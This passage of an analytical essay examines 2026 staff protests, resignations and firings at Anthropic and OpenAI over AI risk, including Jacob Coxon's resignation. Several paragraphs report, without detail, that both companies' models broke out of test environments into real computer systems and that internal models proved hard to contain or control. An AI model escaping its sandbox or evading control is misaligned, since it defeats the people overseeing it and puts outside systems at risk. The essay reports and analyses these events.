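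Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it is close to what Altman said about xAI. Each company justified continuing by pointing to someone less careful. Anthropic did not apply this argument to the Pentagon two days later, when it refused terms that it must have expected a competitor to accept. One difference is that Anthropic lost only a customer by holding to its red lines, whereas it could lose its place among the frontier labs if it stopped development.

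Anthropic's staff could therefore see the company abandon one commitment and keep another in the same week. Employees who cared mainly about surveillance and weapons had reason to admire it, but those who had joined because of the promise to stop had reason to feel let down. If Bobrowsky was right about Sharma's motives for leaving, Sharma belonged to the second group.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

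Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a series of seven posts on X on Tuesday, September 8, before Amodei's call that month to slow AI development. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He accused both of racing toward "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as responsible.

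Coxon's criticism counts against the idea that people with strong values will naturally choose Anthropic, whether or not he thought OpenAI was any better. Like Schwarzer, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he then left because he thought the company's understanding of the risks did not change what it did.

Some of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

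Neither man resigned with Coxon. Someone who expects development to continue anyway may reasonably think that a safety researcher does more good inside a frontier lab than outside it. That belief would also make it easy to keep a well-paid job, so it is hard to infer motives from the decision to stay, as it is from many of the decisions to leave.

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo, a software blogger, thought the reply showed that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, since Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. That is mostly right, but they could still disagree about the important factual question of whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

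Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By September 13, paddo put the views at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024. Coxon was much less senior than Leike, so seniority does not explain the difference. His warning followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

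### The October dismissals and the November doubts

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

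The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He considered talking to METR to be his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

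The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to know what information the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. None of that appears to be public.

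OpenAI and Anthropic already had tense relations with outside evaluators. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, two people told Reuters that, until at least October 5, both companies had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to competitors. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek to approve whole reports, and Anthropic said that its previous evaluators had decided for themselves what to publish. This helps explain why information shared with METR could become a serious matter, but it does not show that the researchers did anything wrong or that OpenAI fired them for dissent.

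By late November, doubts about safety had apparently spread well beyond a few researchers. Axios (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

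Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither reply was a denial. The report can't be used to compare the mood at the two companies, because "many" could mean anything from dozens of people to thousands.

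The dispute had changed a good deal since March. Kalinowski and the letter's signers wanted limits on how customers could use a model, while Coxon and the employees Axios described worried about what the models might do on their own. Anthropic's red lines did not address that concern, so moving there from OpenAI would not have satisfied someone who held it.

### What protest and resignation changed

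The best-documented effect of the staff protests is a passage in a court order. When Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic on March 26, she quoted the 37 employees' warning that the measures would "chill professional debate on the benefits and risks of frontier AI systems". In the forum post *sbaumohl's Shortform*, sbaumohl reproduces the passage and infers that the outcry had partly convinced her. But Lin cited several briefs to support her conclusion and relied heavily on the government's conduct, so she would probably have ruled the same way without the employees' warning. The employees also filed a brief in the Washington case on March 13, according to Clearinghouse, and that court ruled against Anthropic.

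The contract amendment is harder to credit to OpenAI's staff. Newser reported that OpenAI changed the deal "after backlash", and The Pulse of NH described "an onslaught of criticism", but neither separated the effect of employees from that of customers and the press. The amendment also came before the all-hands meeting and before either Schwarzer or Kalinowski left, so their public departures can't have caused it. No source documents a later contract change resulting from Kalinowski's resignation.

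Employees may have had more influence over the pace of development. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that these growing concerns were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. The Associated Press described a narrower pause that affected only some evaluations. The break-ins were an obvious reason to pause even without employees' concerns. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

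Coxon clearly drew attention to the risks. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public interest surged after his posts and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The order of events does not show that he caused those calls, though he may have affected their timing. Amodei said he already agreed with most of what Coxon had written, and the July letter and the break-ins had put pressure on the companies before Coxon resigned.

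A 2018 protest at Google had a more direct result. Employees objected to Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze aerial surveillance images for the military, and their objections contributed to the company's decision not to renew the contract. Nolan noted in her article on the brief that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.
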